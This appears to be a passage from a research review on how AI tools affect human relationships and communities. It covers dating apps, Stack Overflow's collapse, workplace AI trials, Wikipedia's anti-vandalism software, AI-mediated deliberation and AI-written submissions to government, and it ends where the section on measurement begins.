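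A friend who introduces two people has a stake in how they treat each other, which is harder for an app to replace. Hinge has tried a feature called Signals, which highlights people who seem to have taken part consistently and thoughtfully (UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union). This could reward good manners on the app, but a mutual friend would know much more than Hinge about how someone behaves after the first date.

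Other tools help people present themselves. Meta says its Facebook Dating assistant helps users improve their profiles and bring out their best qualities, according to the Cato Institute's *What If Smartphones Aren’t Killing Romance — but Saving It?*. Some people let a chatbot write their side of the conversation, a practice called "chatfishing". In the survey of US singles described earlier, about a quarter had used AI for dating in some way.

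In the model that Ershov and colleagues use to explain their results, less informative profiles make people more likely to show interest in a stranger, but more of the resulting matches are poor. If AI makes everyone sound equally witty, people may therefore go on more first dates and enjoy fewer of them. An AI matchmaker that interviewed its users well, by contrast, could produce fewer but better matches. The same companies offer both kinds of tool, so the overall effect could go either way.

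Most evidence from users is about the dating apps that AI is supposed to improve. In the SSRS survey, 33% of people who had used dating services said the services had a mostly positive effect on their dating and relationships, 20% said mostly negative, and 47% said neither. Some users complain that judging people by swiping on photos of their faces is dehumanizing. Jennifer Gray, who studies dating culture at Monash University, told UMSU that more technology is unlikely to help, because meeting more people also means more rejections and people can only tell in person whether they have a physical connection.

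No published trial appears to have tested whether AI matchmakers lead to more or better relationships than swiping does, or what happens to couples after one of them admits that a chatbot wrote the early messages. Dating companies have made strong claims before. eHarmony said its algorithm was "proven to predict the success of long-term relationships", but Rosenfeld and colleagues see reasons to doubt such claims. The experiments with imagined friends suggest that the admission could hurt, though probably less in an established relationship.

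Some dating apps have added features that involve friends again. Hinge has given friends and family a say in people's profiles (SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026)), and Tinder lets groups of friends match with other groups (SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026)). A friend who helps with a profile can vouch for its owner, but a stranger has less reason to trust that friend than someone who knew them both would. Group matching may do more for the wider social network, because four friends who spend an evening with another four may make new friends even if nobody finds a partner.

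## Online forums, classrooms and workplaces where AI answers questions

Until recently, people with a question that no manual answered usually had to ask another person, on a forum, in a study group or at work. Chatbots now answer many of these questions. Forums and office software keep records, so researchers can compare the years before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI mostly advises people in these settings rather than acting for them. But AI delegates run on the same technology, so this evidence is more direct than evidence from lenders, broadband or dating sites.

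### The fall of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them for free. Askers and answerers are usually strangers, so most exchanges don't create even a weak tie. But the answers stay public, so the next person with the same problem can read them.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, most of whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, because early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics. Over the first six months, Stack Overflow had 15% fewer questions and answers than the comparison implied, and the gap had reached about 25%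 by the end of April 2023. The estimate for questions alone is smaller (10%) and less certain. ChatGPT may also have drawn some people away from the comparison sites, in which case the true effect was larger.

The decline has since gone much further. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
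| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Monthly question counts depend somewhat on the query date. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314 for December 2025.

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. The number of questions fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 15% a year, according to PPC Land. At that pace, the site would still have received nearly 60,000 questions in September 2026. AI is the most plausible reason for most of the shortfall, but some of its effect was probably indirect. When fewer people ask, those who like to answer have less reason to visit. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, which the researchers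 link to the shrinking audience. This resembles the tea-shop model of the Indian villages, in which people stay away because others do, so even programmers who never use AI can lose the forum.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community as saying that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the knowledge disappearing. That is a fair description of the archive, which AI systems still draw on, but a weaker defence of the forum as a place where people help each other, since almost nobody now asks questions there.

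### Why Reddit did not follow

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that Stack Overflow had lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic, by March 2023. They also found that the number of questions on its 50 most popular topics had fallen markedly compared with the same months a year earlier. They found no fall in programming communities on Reddit using the same comparison.

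Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sites to "social fabric". They argue that members of Reddit's programming communities have stronger social bonds, and that a chatbot is a poorer substitute for company than for information. If this is right, communities with strong ties may be little harmed by AI that answers questions. But the researchers inferred the role of bonds by comparing two sites that differ in many other ways. They didn't test whether people with more friends on a site were more likely to stay.

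In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. A factual answer is useful whoever writes it, so if only the bonds between members protected Reddit, the advice communities should have lost posts to ChatGPT. Posts to the advice communities instead rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

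This weakens the social explanation but doesn't refute it, because regulars in an advice community may also enjoy each other's company. Ibrahim and Zaki wanted to compare the advice communities directly with those for grief and other personal troubles, where people want a human reply, but they could not interpret the comparison because trends in the two groups had been diverging for years. When they repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found false effects as large as those in published studies. For example, posts to communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

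Ibrahim and Zaki used software that detects AI text to check whether machine-written posts had hidden a decline in human ones. The share of posts written by AI rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. This was too little to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit, which would have taken 5.1 points. They found no such rise among replies. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also found that AI text was most common in communities where people seek information. It peaked at 6.3% of comments in one of these, a science forum, in July 2023. Forums for people in distress had very little AI text.

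Two other differences between the sites may explain more than bonds do. Stack Overflow accepted only narrow questions with checkable answers, which suited a chatbot well, whereas many people on Reddit want a range of opinions. Stack Overflow was also unfriendly to beginners. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts from new users were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Stack Overflow's moderators had been strict for years before the collapse, so strictness alone can't explain it, but it may have made people quick to leave once they had an alternative.

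Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. Later evidence on Reddit concerns Google's AI Overviews, short summaries with links to their sources that Google began to show above its search results in 2024. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, compared Reddit's adult communities, which Google bars the summaries from citing, with its other communities. After the feature spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12% relative to the adult ones. The gain was more than twice as large where people shared opinions and experiences as where they exchanged facts.

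After Google added AI Mode, which lets people ask the AI follow-up questions, the extra gain in comments for communities based on experience disappeared. The comparison assumes that adult communities are a good guide to how the others would have fared, and the researchers found no clear change in the number of new posts. Still, both features came from the same company and drew on the same discussions, but only the earlier one, which left people with more to ask, led them to other people. An AI delegate could likewise either replace contact with other people or encourage it. It could tell the couple with the leaking pipe which plumber to hire, or tell them that the neighbour downstairs had the same leak last year.

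AI has also given people new things to ask each other about. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes Reddit communities where newcomers learn to use AI tools, including one for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Who stopped taking part

Researchers disagree about who left Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that new members withdrew most, which would make sense if attachment to a community protects the community. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, while posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. The studies define experience differently and use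 different comparisons, so none of them settles who left.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that in the year after ChatGPT's release, people who had previously asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers were less likely to accept them. People who had previously answered questions answered fewer, but askers accepted a larger share of their answers.

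AI may not have caused all of this apparent effect. The researchers sorted people into askers and answerers by what they did in the year before ChatGPT came out. Someone who happened to ask a lot that year would probably have asked less and answered more the next year anyway. Because the sorting period ended on the day ChatGPT came out, this return to normal would look like an effect of AI. But a return to normal doesn't explain why the answers came to resemble ChatGPT's.

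The remaining questions are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while that of advanced questions rose from roughly 15% to 53.8%. They conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists.

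However, these are shares of a total that was collapsing. If the same shares held across the whole site, basic questions fell from about 37,000 a month to fewer than 300, and advanced ones from about 16,000 to 2,200, a smaller drop but still about 86%. Basic questions may also matter more to a community than their content suggests, because they give newcomers a reason to start talking to others and give slightly more experienced members a chance to help.

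### Students who ask AI before their classmates

Helping each other with homework is one way classmates become friends. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Muthusekaran and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 undergraduate computing students at seven North American universities. Students described asking AI for help they would once have sought from each other. When a classmate did ask them a question, they often told the classmate to ask AI. Some felt increasingly isolated and demotivated as the support they had relied on broke down.

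Telling a classmate to ask AI instead is a new way for favours to end. In Kranton's model, people stop helping because they can manage without the other person. A student who sends a classmate to AI can also tell himself that the classmate loses nothing, since AI will answer just as well. A refusal that would once have seemed rude may then seem like good advice, and a student who hears it a few times will probably stop asking.

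Seventeen interviews can reveal a mechanism like this but not how common it is. Computing students were also among the first for whom AI could do most of the coursework. Their isolation may have other causes, and the study had no comparison group of students without AI.

Koonchanok's *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* tracked Reddit communities for the SAT, a US college entrance test, and detected no immediate decline in requests for explanations from other students after ChatGPT's release. This result is compatible with a decline in person, since a student can keep posting online while asking classmates fewer questions. Students on Reddit also ask strangers, whom they don't have to face the next day, and those who had stopped wanting other people's help may never have joined.

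### Email, meetings and working in pairs

Companies can randomly choose which employees get a new tool, so workplaces provide the strongest evidence on what people do when AI becomes available. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues report a six-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs for email, documents and meetings. More than 6,000 employees of large firms took part, and about half got Copilot.

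People who used M365 Copilot spent less time on email but no less time in meetings, where they were most likely to use it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, adds that firms where meeting time fell were no more common than firms where it rose. The researchers suggest that AI summaries make meetings more useful, and that some teams responded by holding more of them.

An employee can shorten her own emails without asking anyone, but she can't cut a meeting her colleagues still expect her to attend. The trial may therefore be a poor guide to offices where everyone has AI and teams have had years to reorganise. It also didn't show whether people talked to each other differently. Less time on email could mean that people sent fewer pointless messages or that they read summaries of what their colleagues wrote.

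Software developers can choose more freely whom to work with. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) examined more than 187,000 developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, between July 2022 and July 2024. GitHub, which hosts much of this software, gave its AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, free to the people who ran the most popular projects, so the researchers could compare developers who just qualified with those who just missed out.

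*Beyond Productivity*, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the results, reports that developers with the assistant spent more of their time writing code and less managing projects. They also worked more independently and tried more unfamiliar projects. Managing an open-source project largely consists of dealing with other people's suggestions and complaints, so many developers may have been glad to do less of it. But those exchanges may be most of the contact that volunteers scattered around the world have with each other. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

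Other evidence from GitHub is mixed. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot increased the code contributed to projects by 5.9%, partly because more developers took part, and that people discussed the code more before accepting it. *Coding Alone?* followed individual developers over time and found that those who produced more code took part less in public discussion and review than before. Their contact with people they had not worked with before also fell, though by less than their other contact. These measures of contact are the closest any of these studies comes to measuring ties, but they cover only public activity, and developers may have moved some conversations to private channels.

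*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can do a colleague's part. The study randomly assigned professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. In the published version, which covers 791 people, individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI, both proposed a balance of the two. A researcher who can get a commercial view from AI has less need to know anyone in the commercial department, so bridging ties may be the most at risk. People also reported more positive feelings when they worked with AI, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that it can fill part of a teammate's social role.

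However, people can enjoy a task without getting to know each other, and the experiment didn't test whether people who had worked in pairs called each other for help months later. A company that looked only at the quality of ideas could conclude that one person with AI is enough, and save a salary, but overlook any help the two would have given each other the following year. Still, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas, which gives companies at least one reason to keep people working in pairs.

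People at work still ask each other for answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents asked AI when they needed an answer. But when asked where they looked for specific answers about their own work, 72% named their colleagues, ahead of the code itself (63%) and documentation (60%). AI may be taking over general questions while colleagues still answer those that require knowledge of their particular workplace. That would protect ties between colleagues better than ties on a public forum for as long as AI systems lack this knowledge, though Stack Overflow and other companies already sell products meant to supply it.

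### Whether AI replaces mentors or only what they teach

The best-known evidence that AI can pass on tacit knowledge comes from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company whose AI system suggested replies to support workers during customer chats. The system had learned from past conversations, including those of the most successful workers. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) reports that productivity rose by 14%. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the study covered 5,179 workers, and that newer and less skilled workers benefited most while the most skilled gained little.

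This pattern is consistent with the system spreading the best workers' habits to everyone else. A good support worker may not be able to explain how she calms an angry customer, but a model trained on her chats can suggest the phrases she would use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that workers who had used the system kept some of their improvement when it broke down, so they had apparently learned from the suggestions and not just copied them.

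So AI can teach at least some of what a mentor teaches, but the study didn't record whether novices asked their colleagues fewer questions. A mentor also gets to know the novice. She finds out that he is patient with confused customers, mentions it when a better job comes up, and may become a friend. A novice who learns from suggested replies could become just as competent without any senior colleague getting to know him. Burtch and colleagues list mentorship and help with finding work among the things that suffer if people stop turning to each other.

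The harm may be smaller than this suggests. Many workplaces never had much mentoring, and a support worker with a queue of customers has little time to teach. If AI handles the routine questions, mentors can spend their time on harder ones. Staff turnover also fell at the company, and people who stay longer have more chance to get to know each other.

Experienced workers supply the knowledge that AI systems learn from and get little in return. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which AI help shortened support chats and raised customers' ratings but disrupted the work of the top performers. A mentor who teaches someone in person is owed a favour and gains a better reputation, but when a system learns from her chats, the person who benefits doesn't know that she was the source.

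### Who will produce the next answers

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could cut off its own supply of knowledge, since models had learned much of what they knew about programming from sites like Stack Overflow. The supply of new public questions has since almost dried up, yet AI systems have become far better at programming. They can learn from documentation and from the code itself, and they can run a program to see whether it works. Stack Overflow has also opened a service where AI agents share solutions with each other. For programming, at least, the fear that AI would run short of knowledge now looks overstated.

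AI agents can make it harder for people to learn from each other because, as Cornelißen points out, each answer ends up in one person's chat history. Five members of a team may separately ask the same question and get five slightly different answers, without learning that the others were stuck too. Cornelißen recommends writing down any solution that took more than five minutes to find. This would preserve the answer, but it wouldn't replace a conversation between teammates.

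The customer support company can get new knowledge more easily than a forum can. Its best workers keep talking to customers whatever their colleagues do, so the system always has new conversations to learn from. A forum gains new knowledge only while people keep asking each other questions.

An AI agent can test a line of code, but it can't acquire much of a neighbourhood's knowledge by itself. For example, it can't learn which plumber understands a building's old valves until somebody has hired him. If every household relies on an agent that ranks that plumber last, nobody will discover his skill, and the agents will have nothing to learn it from.

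## Automation of civic tasks

Civic tasks are the things people do as residents or citizens rather than as customers or friends. People need to know how their local council, benefits office and representatives behave, and they have mostly learned this by dealing with them. Broadband seems to have drawn some Britons away from civic tasks by giving them other ways to spend an evening, whereas AI can do part of these tasks for them.

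| Civic task | Contact it has usually involved | What people could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fault, such as a broken street light | A call to the council, perhaps after asking neighbours whether anyone had rung already | Who is responsible, and who else cares about the street |
| Applying for a benefit | Interviews with an official | How government treats people like them |
| Writing to a representative | A letter and a reply, or a meeting | Whether the representative listens |
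| Deliberating on a public question | A discussion with people who disagree | Why they disagree |
| Volunteering | Work alongside more experienced volunteers | How to do the work, and whom to ask |

Researchers have mostly measured how automation affects speed, output and satisfaction. Some have measured whether people keep participating, which is one component of community cohesion, but few have measured trust or ties between residents.

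### What people learn from dealing with officials

A woman who applies for a benefit may conclude from how the official treats her that government listens to people like her, or that complaining is pointless. Joe Soss argued in *Lessons of welfare* (1999) that clients treat their experience of a welfare agency as evidence of how government works in general, and that this helps explain who later takes part in politics. Political scientists call such effects policy feedback.

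Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, compared three US programmes for people on low incomes. Head Start, which provides education and health services for young children, gives parents a role in running local sites. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash, relies on caseworkers who supervise clients and can penalise them. Public housing assistance follows fixed rules and involves little contact with officials. Programmes could raise or lower civic and political engagement. Their effects tended to be more positive when programmes gave participants a say than when they supervised them.

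People who enrol in different programmes may have differed beforehand, a problem that *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* describes as hard to overcome in this field. Bruch and colleagues adjusted for personal circumstances that most political surveys omit, and compared versions of TANF in different states. If they are right, the effect of automation depends on which encounter it removes. An AI agent that deals with a TANF caseworker for a mother might spare her an experience that discourages voting, but one that attended a Head Start parents' council in her place would deprive her of an experience that encourages it.

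Many encounters between public agencies and their clients are already impersonal, so automating them would remove little warmth. Barnes, Michener and Rains (2023) interviewed 35 staff and 83 people who received food or health benefits. Staff at WIC, a nutrition programme for women and young children, said the programme helped them have personal contact with clients. Staff handling food stamps and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, described pressure to process clients quickly.

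The best randomised evidence suggests that unpleasant encounters do less political damage than the theory predicts. *Does Administrative Burden Affect Welfare Recipients’ Institutional Trust and Political Participation?* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,212 Danes who received unemployment insurance. Researchers asked randomly chosen participants to recall burdensome dealings with the system. This had little effect on their trust in institutions or their willingness to take part in politics, though it may have had a small effect on participation concerning unemployment policy. But all the participants already knew the system, and recalling a bad encounter for a few minutes has a much weaker effect than having one for the first time.

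Some people would be glad never to see a caseworker again, and sparing them a humiliating encounter is a gain even if it doesn't change how they vote. But moving the encounter online doesn't always remove the humiliation. In *Struggling With Digital Administrative Burdens*, a Finnish study, people recovering from mental health problems described digital dealings with the state that made them feel unreliable and inferior. An AI agent that filled in forms and chased replies might protect them better than a website does.

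Using AI to claim benefits may also change how other people see claimants. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky Fink et al., 2026) found that opening a benefit to more people reduced the stigma of claiming it, but making it simpler to claim increased the stigma. The study tested programme design, not AI. If the result carries over, AI that makes claiming easier could help a family financially while lowering their neighbours' opinion of them.

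### Reporting faults near home

Residents of Boston can report potholes, graffiti and broken street lights by phoning 311 or using an app. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite research that found the app increased reports by 33%. The increase could mean that people look after their streets more, or that they leave more of the work to the city.

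Daniel O'Brien has studied why people report local problems. *Uncharted Territoriality in Coproduction* combined the reporting records of 722 users with a survey about their motives and civic activities. People reported problems near home mainly because of territoriality, the researchers' term for identifying with a place and feeling responsible for it. Nearly 80% of reports came from people within two blocks of their home, according to Northeastern University's *What the 311 system can tell us about the future of smart cities*. According to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, people who reported problems were no more likely than other residents to vote, volunteer or join civic activities.

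*Digital Service Delivery for Stronger Communities* (Alper and Eisenson, 2025), a policy brief on Boston, seems to contradict this. Alper and Eisenson say that 311 requests and civic engagement are correlated across the city, and that lower-income communities and communities of colour make fewer requests. This correlation and O'Brien's finding can both be true, because an area with many requests may also have many volunteers, even if different people make the requests. Alper and Eisenson hope that a good experience with 311 will build trust and make civic engagement a habit. O'Brien's results give that hope little support, since people who had used the system were not unusually active in other ways.

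His results are stronger evidence that people report problems out of care for their neighbourhood than that reporting leaves this care intact. A survey of users can't show whether someone who reports graffiti would otherwise have scrubbed it off with a neighbour. AI could also send reports that don't express anyone's care. If the couple's agent spots a broken street light in one of their photos and reports it unasked, the city gets the same information, but nobody on the street has taken responsibility for the problem. But residents of some neighbourhoods report a smaller share of their problems than others, and automatic reports could get their street lights mended too.

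### Letters to representatives

*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell AI-written letters from real ones. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote others in the same style. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators and counted the replies.

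The reply rates differed by only 2% overall. They were nearly identical on gun control and health care, and about 4% lower for AI-written emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. However, a reply doesn't prove that the legislator believed the email or paid attention to it, and the experiment didn't test whether such emails change how legislators and constituents regard each other.

Kreps and Kriner worry that a letter to a legislator, like one of condolence, is weaker evidence that the sender cares if AI wrote it. One person can also pretend to be millions. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million, and a single student had generated about seven million of them with a script. The fraud was easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique, but AI can make every comment different.

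Local knowledge helps some legislators detect fake letters. Some told the researchers that their districts were small enough for them to recognise a fake by the sender's name, and others noticed that a letter mentioned nothing specific to the area. Kreps and Kriner advise legislators to pay less attention to the volume of mail and to rely more on polls and town meetings. If legislators follow this advice, AI could increase face-to-face contact between them and their constituents. But letters from people who can't attend meetings, such as those caring for a spouse at home, would count for less.

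Little published evidence shows how legislators' offices now treat mail written by AI. AI can also write the replies. In experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, people rated their trust in replies that were standard, drafted with AI's help or written entirely by AI. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* concludes that AI increases trust by making replies more personal and responsive. That result concerns trust just after reading a letter, and a standard reply is easy to improve on. If a constituent's AI agent writes to an office where AI answers the mail, she may get a better reply than before without her representative ever hearing of her.

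### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

Wikipedia's volunteers automated part of how they treat newcomers nearly twenty years ago, long enough ago for researchers to observe how this affected who stayed. Anyone can edit the encyclopedia, and other editors undo changes they think are harmful. As many new contributors joined between 2004 and 2007, experienced editors built software to do this faster. Some programs work alone, such as ClueBot NG, which undid more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within about five seconds. Others, such as Huggle, show a person one suspicious edit after another to accept or reject with a click.

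Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, examined whether this drove away people worth keeping. Raters looked at the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year, without seeing the date, and judged which newcomers were trying to help. From 2006 onwards, the share judged to be trying to help stayed at about 80%.

| Newcomers who were trying to help | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
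|---|---|---|
| Had an edit undone in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Each figure is based on only about 80 people, but retention did not recover in later years. Rejection probably contributed to the fall, since newcomers who had edits undone were less likely to stay, but it can't explain all of it. Out of every 100 newcomers, about 12 more had an edit undone in 2007 than in 2006. Only about a quarter of those 12 would otherwise have stayed, so even if rejection drove all of them away, it would account for about 3 of the 14 lost. Deleted articles and rejections after the first session may explain some of the rest.

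The evidence that the software drove newcomers away is weaker than the evidence that rejection did. Newcomers were even less likely to stay if someone had used a tool to reject their edit, but the margin of error for this extra effect runs from almost none to a nearly complete loss. Most of the fall in retention had also happened by early 2007, while tools accounted for none of the rejections of well-meaning newcomers in 2006 and 40% by 2010.

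The clearest effect of automation was on conversation. Wikipedia's custom is that an editor who disagrees with a rejection raises it on the article's discussion page, where the other editor should respond. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often experienced editors did so when a newcomer wrote to them:

| How the experienced editor had undone the change | Share who replied |
|---|---|
| By hand | 67% in 2005, 56% in 2010 |
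| With Twinkle, which adds buttons to the ordinary web page | 53% |
| With Huggle | 7% |

Fully automated programs never replied to the 918 newcomers who tried to start a discussion with one. Twinkle's users replied almost as often as volunteers who worked by hand, which suggests that software can save volunteers effort without ending their conversations with newcomers. Huggle's design, which moves its user straight to the next suspicious edit, may do more harm than automation itself, though people who use Huggle may also be less inclined to talk in the first place.

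Wikipedia later tried to restore human contact. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, a page where experienced volunteers welcome newcomers and answer their questions. In a controlled experiment that Jonathan Morgan and Aaron Halfaker published in 2018, newcomers invited to the Teahouse were more likely to keep editing than those who were not. This is some of the best evidence that a community can repair the damage by having people welcome newcomers again, while keeping the software.

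### Deliberating through an AI mediator

People who disagree about a public question can let AI look for common ground between them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

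1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes.
4. The members rank the best drafts themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.

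Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. Members also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time. The revisions gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's size alone would have justified.

Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, rose by about eight points on average. A group of five split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60, so the rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. But groups did seem to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

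Participants never dealt with each other, so none of this shows that they got on better. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss the chance to build relationships that talking in person offers. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, says that trust, empathy and reciprocity between participants are largely absent. It adds that people may be more candid when nobody can judge them, and that researchers don't yet know whether an agreement lasts without such trust. Participants said they liked the process and learned about other views, but those answers measure satisfaction and learning rather than relationships between participants.

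AI can also support a discussion while people still talk to each other. The essay describes a 2023 study of video discussions on a Stanford platform, in which participants were about as likely to say they had "learned a lot about people very different from me" with an automated moderator as with a human one. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups dividing money between charities felt almost as well heard with an AI facilitator (4.4) as without one (4.5).

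In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI only before the discussion. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a disputed policy by text in groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, participants either answered an AI's questions about their own and opposing views, wrote down their thoughts alone, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers instructed the AI to stay neutral and not to supply arguments.

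Groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31), with signs that members gave better reasons and tried harder to find agreement. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. The same AI model both questioned the participants and graded the discussions, so its grades may have been biased towards the style it had encouraged. The researchers checked its grading against another model and against people's judgements of 108 messages.

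The AI had a smaller effect on how participants felt about their opponents. Before the discussion, those who had talked to the AI felt slightly more empathy for the other side than those who had reflected alone (d = 0.15). That gap remained after the discussion, but the AI group felt no detectably greater empathy than people who had watched the video. Talking to two strangers apparently had much of the same effect as talking to the AI, which is a reason to use AI to prepare people for meetings but not to replace the meetings.

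### Claims, complaints and comments in 2025 and 2026

Many people now use AI to write to government. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which officials or credible outside sources linked AI to a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In almost every case, people used AI only to write the text. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents handling whole applications alone.

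Schmitz and colleagues' method can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. The cases also concern workload, not trust or ties between people. Claimants who used to give up after a refusal can now appeal, which may be AI's main benefit to them, but the researchers found no evidence that people in the German cases win more often.

Surges can also affect people who don't use AI. Suppose an office can handle 100 claims a week and receives 90. If AI raises the number to 108, the backlog grows by eight a week, and after a year everyone waits about a month longer, including people who filled in the form by hand. Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases. In 21 they introduced AI tools of their own, in 14 they made requests harder to submit, and in 13 they made small changes to the service. Japanese officials blocked some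 comments by internet address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such obstacles mostly deter people who are poor or less used to computers. A government could also require people to apply in person. This would restore contact with officials, but people are unlikely to learn from it what they would learn from a parents' council.

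Complaining through AI can also keep people with the same problem apart, as with the tenants whose agents each deal with one leak. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people get a private explanation or draft from a chatbot, not public recognition. A hundred residents could each send a well-argued objection to the same planning application without learning about the others. Some planning authorities in Britain have begun using AI to analyse such responses, so residents' objections may not bring them into contact with a planner either.

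Welfare recipients are also warier of AI than others assume. The science news service idw reports a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which recipients rejected AI-supported decisions more often than other people did, even when the system was expected to be faster. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when they were paid to guess accurately. A government that judges an AI system by average satisfaction could therefore miss a loss of trust among the people who use the service most.

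AI has also taken over some of the work of keeping in touch with isolated people. Cities in South Korea have used CareCall, an AI system that phones people who live alone to ask how they are, while staff monitor the calls. In a 2023 study based on interviews and focus groups, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues reported that it eased loneliness and reduced the staff's workload. The study did not compare it with calls from people. Such a system is closer to a companion than an intermediary for the person who answers, but it stands in for a volunteer who used to make the calls. Isolated people may see more of others if volunteers use the time saved to visit those who sounded unwell, but they may lose the only caller who could have become a friend if a charity stops recruiting volunteers.

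When a council uses AI to summarise its meetings, a parent who can't leave the children can catch up the next morning, but a neighbour who would otherwise have attended may read the summary instead. Counting readers or hours of typing saved wouldn't distinguish between these two cases. The council would need to know who used to attend, whether they still do, and whether anyone who started by reading the summaries later came in person.

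## How the effects could be measured

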